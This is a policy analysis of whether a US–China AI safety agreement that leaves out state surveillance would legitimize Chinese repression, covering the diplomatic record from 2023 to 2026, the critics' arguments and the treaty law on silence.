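# Would an AI safety agreement with China that omits surveillance legitimize repression?

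## US–China AI agreements so far and what they say about surveillance

The United States and China are the two leading developers of AI, and since 2023 their governments have talked, with long gaps, about its possible dangers. Some officials and researchers in both countries want the talks to lead to a catastrophic-risk agreement. Under such an agreement, states would limit AI dangers that could kill very many people, such as AI-made pathogens and major cyberattacks, or cause humans to lose control of AI systems. As of December 2026, the United States and China have no binding agreement of this kind. The record so far consists of a declaration that both governments endorsed alongside many others, a statement about nuclear weapons, and a series of talks and summit announcements.

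China's government practises AI surveillance, a state's use of AI to identify, track, profile or censor people, for example through face recognition or automated monitoring of speech. Some human-rights advocates and legislators raise the legitimation objection, which is that a catastrophic-risk agreement with China would make AI-assisted repression more accepted if it did not mention surveillance. A silent agreement is one whose text neither limits nor approves state surveillance. The objection concerns a future agreement, but the record since 2023 shows what the two governments have been willing to put in writing together and what they have left out.

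A treaty binds a state only after the state ratifies it, meaning gives its final consent, which in many democracies requires a vote of the legislature. A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not legally binding and usually needs no such vote.

### What a catastrophic-risk agreement would cover

The likely contents of an agreement have to be inferred from what officials and advisers have proposed. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks would aim to keep powerful AI models from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal groups. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in the newsletter aisafetychina, collected proposals that Chinese scholars published around the visit. These proposals are not government policy, but they contribute to the debate in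 Beijing.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended narrow areas of shared risk: the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors, and AI malfunctions that the other side might mistake for a deliberate attack. She suggested modest measures, including technical exchanges on how to test models, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control over autonomous systems, the protection of critical infrastructure, and red lines for AI in the command of nuclear weapons. She added that China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, gave the widest list, which included deepfakes, employment, climate change and "ethical and legal challenges".

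Analysts based in the United States drew a similar boundary. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute expected Beijing to have a real interest in a protocol on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and crisis communication. She attributed this interest to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the American company Anthropic had released only to a small group. She wrote that Chinese officials first thought the model was hype, then began to worry that such systems would leave Chinese networks exposed.

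None of these lists includes state surveillance. The recurring items are negotiable because they endanger both governments. AI surveillance is something one government does to people under its rule without endangering either government, so a negotiator looking for overlapping interests has no obvious reason to bring it up.

### AI surveillance in China

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the practices the objection is about. Ryan, Allen and colleagues wrote it for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group. China's camera networks were already well documented, so the report focuses on what changed between 2023 and 2025, chiefly the arrival of large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

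They found AI at every stage of criminal justice. Police use it for mass surveillance and to predict offences. The central government is pressing courts to use it for routine paperwork and for recommending judgments and sentences, which they think could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal. Prisons are adopting it too. iFlyTek stands out as a supplier of language-model systems at every stage.

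Online censorship is more automated. AI systems scan huge volumes of posts, flag likely violations and delete banned material within seconds. Chinese law requires companies to censor their own platforms, which has created a market for censorship tools that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell to smaller firms. But Ryan and colleagues studied more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and concluded that the system still needs people for cultural and political judgement. They also tested Chinese models on 200 politically sensitive images and found that images are censored as well as text, at several layers of the software.

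The finding most relevant to repression is that the Chinese state is funding and supporting AI models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Their stated purpose is to monitor and control communication in those languages across text, audio and video. The state stepped in because commercial models, including DeepSeek's, handle languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for effective monitoring, and the small market gives companies little reason to improve them. Some of the state-backed models are being tested and others are still in development. China also seeks to use them on members of the same ethnic groups in countries along the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme.

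Much of this evidence comes from procurement documents, corporate filings and job postings, which are good evidence of what Chinese agencies want and buy but weaker evidence of how well the systems work once installed. The report also focuses on the areas where change was fastest rather than the full range of AI use in China. Even with those limits, it shows that the systems now entering police work and censorship belong to the same family of models that the safety talks are about.

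### Bletchley, Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2023–2024

In November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a British government summit, after a dispute over whether to invite China. The declaration is a political commitment that creates no enforceable duties and needed no parliament's approval. It covers "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The signatories recognised that these models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

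The declaration lists the protection of human rights, privacy and data protection among the matters that need attention. It contains nothing about state surveillance or the conduct of any particular government. China signed it, which could be read as proof that Beijing will accept human rights language in an AI safety text, or as a sign that language this general commits Beijing to very little.

Two weeks later President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed to set up formal talks on AI between their governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result because neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear. Officials from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments met a Chinese delegation in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The delegation came from five government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. One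 of the five was the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the Chinese internet and shares authority over the committee that drafts technical standards for AI censorship.

The Geneva talks produced no joint statement. In its own statement, the White House said the two sides had exchanged views on their approaches to AI safety, but it reported no shared positions. It also said the American delegation had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), which matters a good deal for the legitimation objection. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

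American officials complained to Chinese officials about Chinese uses of AI in a meeting about AI risk, and told the public that they had. Talks can therefore cover issues that a joint text omits, though it is less certain how much this helps. The White House did not specify what it meant by "misuse", which could refer to surveillance, hacking, propaganda abroad or all three. A complaint in one government's press statement also places no obligation on the other government, which can leave it out of its own account.

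The one substantive AI commitment of the Biden years followed in November 2024, when the two presidents met in Peru. The news report *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon* quotes the White House as saying that both leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This too is a political commitment with no means of verification. It covers only that decision and does not address human rights or surveillance. Chinese experts have nonetheless treated it as a foundation. Sun, for example, proposed extending it to Britain, France and Russia and adding operational rules. After the Geneva meeting, formal discussion of AI risk between the two governments stopped for two years.

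### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended the pause, at least by China's account. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*). Bessent, too, spoke of coming talks on AI "protocols" and counted them among the visit's three most important achievements.

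The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) has paragraphs on Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef, poultry, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but does not mention AI. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise noted that China had announced an AI dialogue while the United States had issued no similar statement. At this stage the two governments had only an understanding to hold talks, which China had officially announced and a US cabinet member had confirmed in remarks.

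The White House fact sheet mentions neither AI nor human rights, so human rights were missing from its account of the whole summit, not just the AI talks. CSIS listed surveillance among the issues that went unaddressed in Beijing, but it was referring to Chinese-made cars that might collect data on Americans. The Chinese government's surveillance of people in China is a separate issue, though the two are easily confused in American politics because both are called surveillance.

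### The dialogue and incident channel, September 2026

Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but China's commerce ministry did not announce a first AI dialogue until 24 September. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that it took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations. At the talks before Xi's state visit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

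The state visit of 23–25 September then produced the closest thing so far to a US–China agreement on AI risk. The two countries issued separate lists of outcomes. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces the Chinese list in full, with AI as item seven. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both the American and Chinese wording of the AI item, which match closely.

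| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human rights or surveillance in this item | None | None |

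The visible difference is the name used for AI. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has called all AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, not only systems that surpass human beings. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese list doesn't mention this agreement, and Chinese officials kept writing "AI".

Both versions provide for talks and a way to send warnings. Neither limits what either country may build or do, requires ratification, or defines an "incident." Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The undefined term could in principle cover anything, but the American proposal concerned threats to national security, and it is hard to see how a Chinese police database would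 qualify.

The eight Chinese items include nothing on human rights, but they do include the principle that the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", which rights advocates may read with suspicion. In May the White House had mentioned only fairness and reciprocity. In Chinese diplomacy "respect" commonly includes non-interference in a country's internal affairs, and Beijing considers its treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans an internal affair. Xi also told Trump that the two countries could together "guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", ChinaTechNews.com reported. Xi was describing a danger both governments face, whereas American officials in Geneva had used "misuse" for something China was doing.

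The American government also set a limit when Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An administration that holds this view is unlikely to want a detailed AI treaty, with or without a surveillance clause.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

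Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, contains one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is Xi's recommendation, not a joint undertaking, and none of the remarks the account attributes to Trump mention AI. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured at least some minimum guardrails but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

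Bessent made the broadest claim about what Trump and Xi agreed on AI. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. If that is right, the two leaders have widened the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to armed force in general. But the Chinese account includes no such agreement, and Bessent's description varied within one interview, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". The agreement is at most an oral political commitment with uncertain terms.

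None of the three versions mentions human rights or surveillance. The shared phrase "human control" could do little to address either, because a face-recognition network that police direct and that works as they intend is fully under human control.

Both governments had promised a session of the new dialogue for November, separate from the leaders' meeting. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described that session as still to come and reported no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next round discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A photo caption with the article still gave November as the date of the next dialogue.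 It remains unclear whether the session took place that month and, if so, what resulted.

Nothing the two governments have publicly agreed, from Bletchley to Shenzhen, addresses state surveillance. The Bletchley Declaration comes closest, with general language on human rights and privacy. In Geneva, the American side raised Chinese misuse of AI, but only on its own behalf. The nuclear statement and the September 2026 understanding are agreements that don't mention surveillance, while the Beijing and Shenzhen meetings produced announcements and interviews but no joint text on AI. None of the six is a ratified treaty.

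## The objection, who makes it and its five premises

The United States and China have agreed on so little text that people who fear an agreement would legitimize repression have mostly written about talks that had not yet happened. The clearest statements date from the autumn of 2023, when British politicians argued over whether China should attend the Bletchley Park summit, and from the weeks after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The 2023 critics wanted to keep China out altogether, for largely different reasons from the 2026 critics, who accepted talks but warned about how the United States might conduct them.

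### Wang and the Human Rights Foundation

Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, came closest to making the legitimation objection in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), an article for Lawfare, an American site on law and national security. Wang starts from the view that military escalation, cyberattacks and loss of control over powerful systems make some cooperation "not only desirable but necessary".

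Wang asks why people in China seem so comfortable with AI. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Wang distrusts the contrast because people who criticise state uses of AI in China risk punishment. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised face recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and more recently warned that a proposed national cyber-identification system would greatly extend state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Complaints about scams and job losses do circulate, but the government has crushed the independent organisations that could turn complaints into pressure. AI surveillance makes these organisations harder to rebuild because the state can watch activists as they find one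 another, communicate and act together.

Wang therefore expects American officials to negotiate under pressure from an open debate among courts, companies and campaigners, while Chinese officials bring a single state position. She also says Beijing counts ideological control and regime security, the protection of the party's hold on power, as core parts of "AI safety". She concludes that negotiating as if Beijing's stated priorities were everything "China" cares about "risks reinforcing the very system that suppresses those voices".

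That warning applies only if American negotiators make a mistake they could avoid. Wang neither asks for a surveillance clause nor opposes an agreement without one. She also does not define "reinforcing," which could mean that Beijing gains prestige, that the talks crowd out people the Chinese delegation does not represent, or both.

Three months earlier, Wang (2026) had been more specific about the mechanism in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, which covers China's own proposals for global AI rules. She found the same emphasis on sovereignty and the same omissions in one Chinese document after another. Beijing's 2025 action plan, for example, calls for the protection of privacy and data but leaves out freedom of expression and access to information. Wang thinks such documents do harm even when they consist of platitudes, because they normalize putting state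 authority before individual rights. She expects them to produce norms that "legitimize expansive governmental discretion" over those rights.

This is the most explicit account in either article of how omission could lead to legitimation, but it concerns texts that China drafts or promotes among many governments. Wang did not apply it to an agreement on pathogens or cyberattacks that the United States would help write. As a co-author, the United States could either block the language she fears or give it more authority.

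A week after the Lawfare article, the Human Rights Foundation, or HRF (2026), published a short post urging "clear-eyed caution" about any US–China cooperation on AI and saying that AI guardrails must not mean ignoring Chinese censorship, surveillance and repression. Of all the statements on the 2026 talks, this comes closest to objecting to an agreement that omits surveillance. But by "ignoring", HRF may mean leaving surveillance out of the text of an agreement, or it may only mean that the United States would stop confronting it by any means. A parallel track, in which governments pursue human rights through separate talks, laws or sanctions, would address only the second concern. HRF also relied on Wang's article for its reasoning, so the two statements are weak evidence that the worry is widespread.

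### The dispute over China's invitation to Bletchley

On 26 October 2023, a week before the summit, the former prime minister Liz Truss published a letter asking her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation. According to City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, she was "deeply disturbed" that Britain would welcome representatives of a state that had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions". She wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She thought Britain's 2020 decision to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, from its 5G networks should have guided the invitations. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) adds that she wanted Sunak to work with allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy".

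Truss also gave a different reason, that no reasonable person expected China to abide by anything the summit agreed. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, gave a third, which concerned Britain's standing more than China's. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported his view that the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China "only makes us look weak".

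Truss's letter is about the same subject as the legitimation objection but doesn't make its central claim. She objected to who would attend the summit, and her complaint would have been just as strong if the organisers had put surveillance at the top of the agenda. She also didn't argue that the summit would make repression more acceptable to anyone, though a reader could easily add that step.

The government answered Truss by arguing that it had to engage with China. A minister had already told Parliament in a written answer (UK Parliament, *China*, 2023) that leaving out a country so advanced in AI would make it impossible to keep the British public safe. On the day of Truss's letter, Sunak acknowledged in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that some people wanted to exclude China, but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers.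 Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, argued in an interview (City A.M., *UK minister*) that it would be unsafe to have one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for the rest of the world. He added that the summit would deal only with safety and that Britain would share technical advances only with its allies. The organisers also planned to limit China's participation by admitting its officials on the first day and keeping the second for like-minded countries.

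Berry wants a single method, but a point Wang made three years later could be raised against it. If Beijing includes ideological control in safety, a common method must explicitly exclude it. Otherwise the parties may both use the word "safety" but agree on little about what it means.

When the summit ended, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that those who had opposed inviting China and those who had thought an agreement with it impossible "were wrong". China's signature disproved the prediction that it would never sign, but it barely weakened Truss's case. She had doubted that China would keep its promises, and the Bletchley Declaration imposed no duties that anyone could use to check. Someone who fears that an agreement would legitimize repression would go further and count the signature as part of the harm.

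Beijing's critics in Parliament were divided over the invitation. Forrest and Devlin also reported that Bob Seely, a Conservative on the foreign affairs committee who had pressed for a tougher China policy, called it "broadly good news". Yet he feared that "bad rulers" would use AI to analyse dissent before it happened and make opposition to dictatorships impossible. Seely took AI-assisted repression at least as seriously as Truss did but reached the opposite conclusion about the summit.

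### What other rights groups and legislators have asked for

The presidential meetings of 2026 gave campaigners several occasions to say what they wanted from Washington and Beijing. On 16 September, before Xi's state visit, Chinese Human Rights Defenders led about 30 organisations in a joint appeal, published as Uyghur Human Rights Project's *An Open Letter to Chinese Communist Party General Secretary Xi Jinping* (2026). It contains four demands:

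- Release prisoners of conscience and people whom the authorities have detained because of a relative's activism.
- Announce an intention to repeal or amend laws that breach human rights obligations, including the Hong Kong National Security Law and the new Ethnic Unity and Progress Law.
- Let people abroad, the Dalai Lama among them, travel safely to China to rejoin their families and communities.
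- Promise that the visiting delegation will not retaliate against protesters or their relatives.

None of the four concerns AI, although many of the signatories report that Chinese agents have harassed or surveilled them in the United States. But the letter went to Xi, so a demand about what the American government should sign would have been out of place.

The World Uyghur Congress did address the American government, asking Trump to make an end to the abuses a condition of normal relations with China, according to IANS's *Uyghur group calls on Trump to raise issue of human rights abuses* (2026). Such a condition might cover an AI agreement, but it would equally cover trade, and the group did not single out AI. IANS's *Trump-Xi recent meeting under scrutiny for silence on Uyghur human rights abuses* (2026) described criticism of both governments for leaving the Uyghurs out of their statements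 after the May summit, but that criticism was aimed at the summit as a whole.

Uyghur organisations do campaign on AI, but on issues other than safety agreements. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026) blamed American and allied companies for supplying cloud computing, advanced chips, software and investment that Chinese entities use for surveillance in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, and called for export controls that reach these services. In October, the Uyghur Transitional Justice Database's *China's Growing Global Influence* (2026) warned that people abroad who use Chinese models may receive normal-looking answers without noticing that political filtering has removed something. A catastrophic-risk agreement would not necessarily affect either the supply of technology to China or the spread of Chinese censorship abroad.

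Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, published its experts' advice before the May summit. Its chief executive, Jamie Fly, wanted the United States to use its leverage to support political prisoners, ethnic minorities and Taiwan's autonomy. Its technology analyst, Kian Vesteinsson, proposed new export controls on advanced chips, with licences that would restrict military and police uses. Neither discussed the terms of an AI safety agreement.

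Human Rights Watch (2023) has documented how the authorities in Xinjiang use phone apps, biometric data and AI to pick out people they consider untrustworthy. The Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China's *Statement on Witness Testimony Reveals Evolved Xinjiang Persecution to Evade Detection* condemns mass surveillance in the region after a former police officer described it. Duncan Smith co-chaired this network of legislators in 2020, according to Hudson Institute's *Transcript* (2020). Both organisations were writing about the repression itself, so this doesn't show what either thinks of AI talks.

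Rights groups had complained about what the Bletchley summit left out, but mainly to its British hosts. David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty International wrote in *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* (PoliticsHome) that the declaration paid "lip service to human rights" because it omitted governments' existing obligations under international law. They mentioned China only as a signatory and gave welfare systems and face recognition as examples of present harm. ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, asked Britain to roll back its own mass surveillance. These groups worry more broadly that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, and that objection would apply to an agreement among democracies too.

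Comments on AI talks in the US Congress were also about other issues. Semafor asked three senators about the planned dialogue in May 2026. Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was trustworthy and expected it to steal intellectual property, James Lankford supported talks, and Andy Kim was open to them but wanted details; none of them raised surveillance. Select Committee Democrats (2026), the minority on the House committee on China, wanted Trump to confront Xi over the Uyghurs and to keep chip controls. One of them, André Carson, warned against a "dystopian CCP vision of surveillance and censorship", but he was arguing for American leadership in AI. Leading members of a congressional human rights commission asked Trump to raise prisoners' cases, a request that HRF (2026) welcomed.

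The objection is rare in its exact form. Wang and HRF come closest, but HRF follows Wang, and neither opposes an agreement. Anger at official silence, fear of AI surveillance, and reluctance to give Beijing something for nothing are far more common, and campaigners could quickly combine them into the full objection if a draft agreement appeared. A group's list of priorities before a summit also shows only what it chose to press at that time, and it is more natural for campaigners to press for the release of prisoners they know by name than to dispute the wording of a text that does not exist.

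### Three other objections to a deal with China

Critics often combine the legitimation objection with others, as Truss did, and a reply to one can leave the rest standing.

One objection is that China will cheat. When Biden and Xi agreed to AI talks in November 2023, critics told The Washington Times (2023) that Beijing could not be trusted to honour a deal. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reported a later version, in which Beijing has long dissembled in arms control and military communication and would use AI talks as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. Reliable verification would answer the fear of cheating but not the concern about legitimation. It would even add to that concern, because a Chinese government that verifiably kept its word on pathogens and cyberattacks would look more respectable.

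Others think that the United States must win the AI race. Asked how Washington should approach AI talks with China, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued against selling advanced technology to rivals "because we want to be ahead" (The Star, *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make*, 2026). This is a reason not to help any strong competitor, however it treats its citizens. Legislators combine it with human rights arguments because one policy can serve both purposes. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a House Democrat, defended export controls on the grounds that they slow the Chinese army's modernisation, prevent human rights abuses and help America win in AI.

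Some also object to American leaders receiving Xi at all without progress on human rights. During the state visit in September, Representative Jim McGovern called for "no Xi in DC without human rights", according to Radio Free Asia's *Uyghur advocates in Washington rally against visit by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026). He was objecting to the honour of the visit, whatever was on the agenda. Someone could agree with him about the visit and still want technical officials from both countries to meet in Geneva to discuss how to keep AI from helping terrorists make pathogens.

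### The argument in five premises

None of these people sets out the legitimation objection in full. Assembled from its parts, it has five premises.

1. **Silence signals acceptance.** When a democracy signs an AI agreement with China that omits surveillance, others conclude that it accepts the surveillance or has stopped caring about it.
2. **A shared term lends approval.** Beijing includes regime security in "AI safety", so a democracy that signs a text promoting "AI safety" lends approval to AI built to protect the party.
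3. **An agreement raises the government's standing.** The Chinese government gains a reputation as a responsible power, which helps it dismiss its critics.
4. **A separate AI track gives up leverage.** Democracies hand Beijing something it wants without asking for any change in how it treats people.
5. **The reduction in risk does not justify these costs.**

The conclusion is that democracies should not sign a silent agreement.

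A government or practice gains legitimacy when some audience comes to see it as rightful, so the objector has to name the audience. The premises about silence, terminology and standing could each concern Chinese citizens, foreign governments considering Chinese surveillance equipment, or the public in democracies. An agreement might sway only one of these audiences.

The leverage premise differs from the others because, strictly speaking, it describes a drawback of a separate AI agreement rather than a form of legitimation. A democracy could waste a bargaining chip without changing anyone's opinion of Beijing. The premise belongs in the argument because the same critics tend to care about both leverage and legitimation.

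An objector can claim any one of these four drawbacks without the others. Someone who came to believe that nobody takes silence about surveillance as approval, for example, could still hold that the agreement wastes leverage. The remaining premise, that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, depends on at least one of the four. The conclusion also needs this premise, because the other four alone would show only that omitting surveillance has drawbacks.

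Only the premise about silence depends wholly on the omission of surveillance. HRF's remark about "ignoring" repression is the closest anyone comes to stating that premise. The premise is also the hardest to limit to China, because if leaving surveillance out of an AI agreement signals acceptance, the same agreement would signal acceptance of the British systems that ARTICLE 19 wanted to roll back.

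Whether Wang's premise about terminology applies depends on the agreement's wording. It would largely not apply to a text that named pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control and never used the term "AI safety", but it would apply to one that had a paragraph on privacy and no definition of safety. The ambiguity could easily enter. Lankford, who supports talks, told Semafor that China would face "threats on their culture" from AI just as the United States would. He was probably not thinking of censorship, but a Chinese censor could also agree that AI threatens China's culture.

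The premise about standing also applies to agreements that address surveillance. A surveillance clause might even increase the prestige, because Beijing could point to it as proof of good conduct. Wang notes in her March article that China and France issued a joint statement in 2024 saying that AI should respect linguistic and cultural diversity, while Chinese authorities were using data-driven systems to police minorities. The premise also counts against climate agreements and trade deals. Anyone who relies on it has to explain why granting China respectability through an AI safety agreement is worse than doing so through the agreements democracies already sign with it on other subjects.

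The leverage premise holds only if Beijing wants an AI agreement enough to make human rights concessions for it. The World Uyghur Congress and Freedom House both want Washington to bargain harder, but neither claims that an AI safety agreement would provide useful leverage. The September letter to Xi is an example of such bargaining. Its signatories told him that releasing prisoners and reforming laws would reduce criticism of his visit, so they assumed he might make those changes to improve his reputation. A government that improved his reputation through an AI agreement, without asking for human rights concessions, would weaken their offer.

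British ministers' replies in 2023 were almost entirely about weighing costs and benefits. Sunak and Berry argued that the danger was too great to leave China out. They did not deny that China used technology for repression, or that an invitation conferred some status. An objector can answer them by showing that the particular agreement would reduce the danger very little, and the suspicion that China will cheat supports this answer. Or the objector can hold that legitimation does so much harm that even a real reduction in catastrophic risk is not worth it, which is much harder to defend. Wang cannot easily give either answer, because she thinks cooperation is necessary.

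### Caution or rejection

Each premise has a modest version and a strong one. The modest versions describe flaws in the agreement that negotiators could fix, but the strong versions imply that it can't be fixed and should be rejected.

| Premise | Version that calls for caution | Version that calls for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Some audiences may misread the omission, so signatories should say publicly that they do not accept surveillance | Audiences will read any omission as acceptance, whatever the signatories add |
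| Shared term | "Safety" is ambiguous, so the text should name the dangers it covers | Beijing will use any text on AI risk to justify regime security |
| Standing | Ceremony adds prestige, so officials should sign without a summit | Any agreement adds prestige that helps Beijing dismiss its critics |
| Leverage | Democracies should keep sanctions and export controls out of the bargain | Democracies should withhold the agreement itself until repression eases |
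| Weighing | The costs are worth reducing where this does not endanger the agreement | The costs exceed the benefit even after every repair |

Wang and HRF hold versions from the column on caution. Truss wanted to exclude China, but on grounds that mostly lie outside the table.

A critic in the caution column compares an agreement that omits surveillance with a better agreement, and so can agree with everything Sunak said about the danger and still ask for changes. In the rejection column, the alternative is no agreement, so the critic has to accept the risk that the agreement would have reduced.

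A demand for a surveillance clause is a request for a better text as long as Beijing might agree to it. If Beijing refuses and the critic will not accept an agreement without the clause, the demand amounts to rejection. Beijing will probably refuse a clause that touches Xinjiang or Tibet, which it considers internal matters. Rushan Abbas, who directs Campaign for Uyghurs, disputed that view at the September rally, telling the crowd that "genocide and cultural erasure is not an internal matter". Critics who ask for a clause would therefore need to decide in advance whether they prefer an agreement without one to no agreement.

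## What an agreement means when it says nothing about surveillance

The premise that silence signals acceptance combines two claims. The first is that a democracy gives up some of its legal grounds for objecting to surveillance when it signs an agreement that omits the subject. The second is about how people react to the signing. The legal claim depends on what the agreement contains, and critics sometimes call an agreement silent when its provisions do address surveillance.

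A text can deal with state surveillance in five ways:

- It can leave surveillance outside its scope, as an agreement solely about AI-made pathogens would.
- It can expressly exempt surveillance from a rule that would otherwise cover it, usually on grounds of national security.
- It can affirm sovereignty or non-interference, which a government can then quote at its critics.
- It can grant new powers, for instance by requiring states to be able to intercept messages.
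- It can endorse a practice, for instance by praising the use of AI to keep public order.

An agreement is silent on surveillance only if it leaves surveillance outside its scope. The US–China texts so far are silent in this sense, although the word "respect" in China's list of September 2026 outcomes leans towards affirming sovereignty.

### How treaty law treats silence

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose (reproduced in Villiger 2009, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*). The context includes the preamble and annexes. The United States never ratified the convention, but the law firm Aceris Law notes that its rules of interpretation are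 customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

Under these rules, an agreement to keep terrorists from making pathogens with AI does not approve face recognition in Xinjiang, because its text would not mention the practice and its purpose would not require it. If states may do whatever no rule forbids, the agreement's silence would leave China free to continue, but China would have the same freedom without the agreement.

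Article 31 still creates two risks for drafters. The preamble counts as context, so a sentence there praising each country's own path of AI governance could be read as approving surveillance, even if the articles do not. Terms also take their ordinary meaning, so a broad duty to "prevent misuse" could include monitoring the people who use AI.

A state's failure to object, as distinct from a gap in a treaty's text, can count as consent, which international lawyers call acquiescence. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that a temple on the Thai border belonged to Cambodia, partly because Thai officials had received a map showing it in Cambodia and had not objected for many years. The International Law Commission (2014), a UN body of legal experts, applied similar reasoning to treaties in a provisional text, writing that one party's silence about how another carries out a treaty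 can amount to acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". The International Law Commission (2018) was later more cautious about opinions from the expert committees that some treaties set up, concluding that a state's silence about such an opinion does not by itself imply agreement.

Chinese police surveillance would not normally be a way of carrying out an agreement on pathogens, so other parties would have no treaty reason to protest it. But if Beijing described a monitoring programme as its way of implementing the agreement, the circumstances would call for a reaction, and a democracy that stayed quiet for years would weaken its position. It could protect itself with a short diplomatic note rejecting the interpretation.

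### The human rights duties that bind China

A new agreement on one subject leaves a state's duties on other subjects in place. The United States and China also could not release each other from their duties under human rights treaties, because each owes those duties to all the other parties too.

But China is still bound only by the duties it has accepted. It has ratified or joined the UN treaties on racial discrimination, discrimination against women, torture, the rights of the child, economic and social rights, and the rights of people with disabilities. It signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must avoid defeating its purpose, which is a much weaker duty than complying with the treaty.

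The gap matters because Article 17 of the covenant protects everyone from arbitrary interference with privacy. China has accepted privacy duties towards children and people with disabilities under treaties specific to those groups, but no treaty it has ratified gives adults in general the same protection. The racial discrimination convention is more useful to Uyghurs and Tibetans because it forbids ethnic discrimination in freedom of movement, religion and expression. It therefore applies to a police system that singles out Uyghurs, regardless of what an AI agreement covers.

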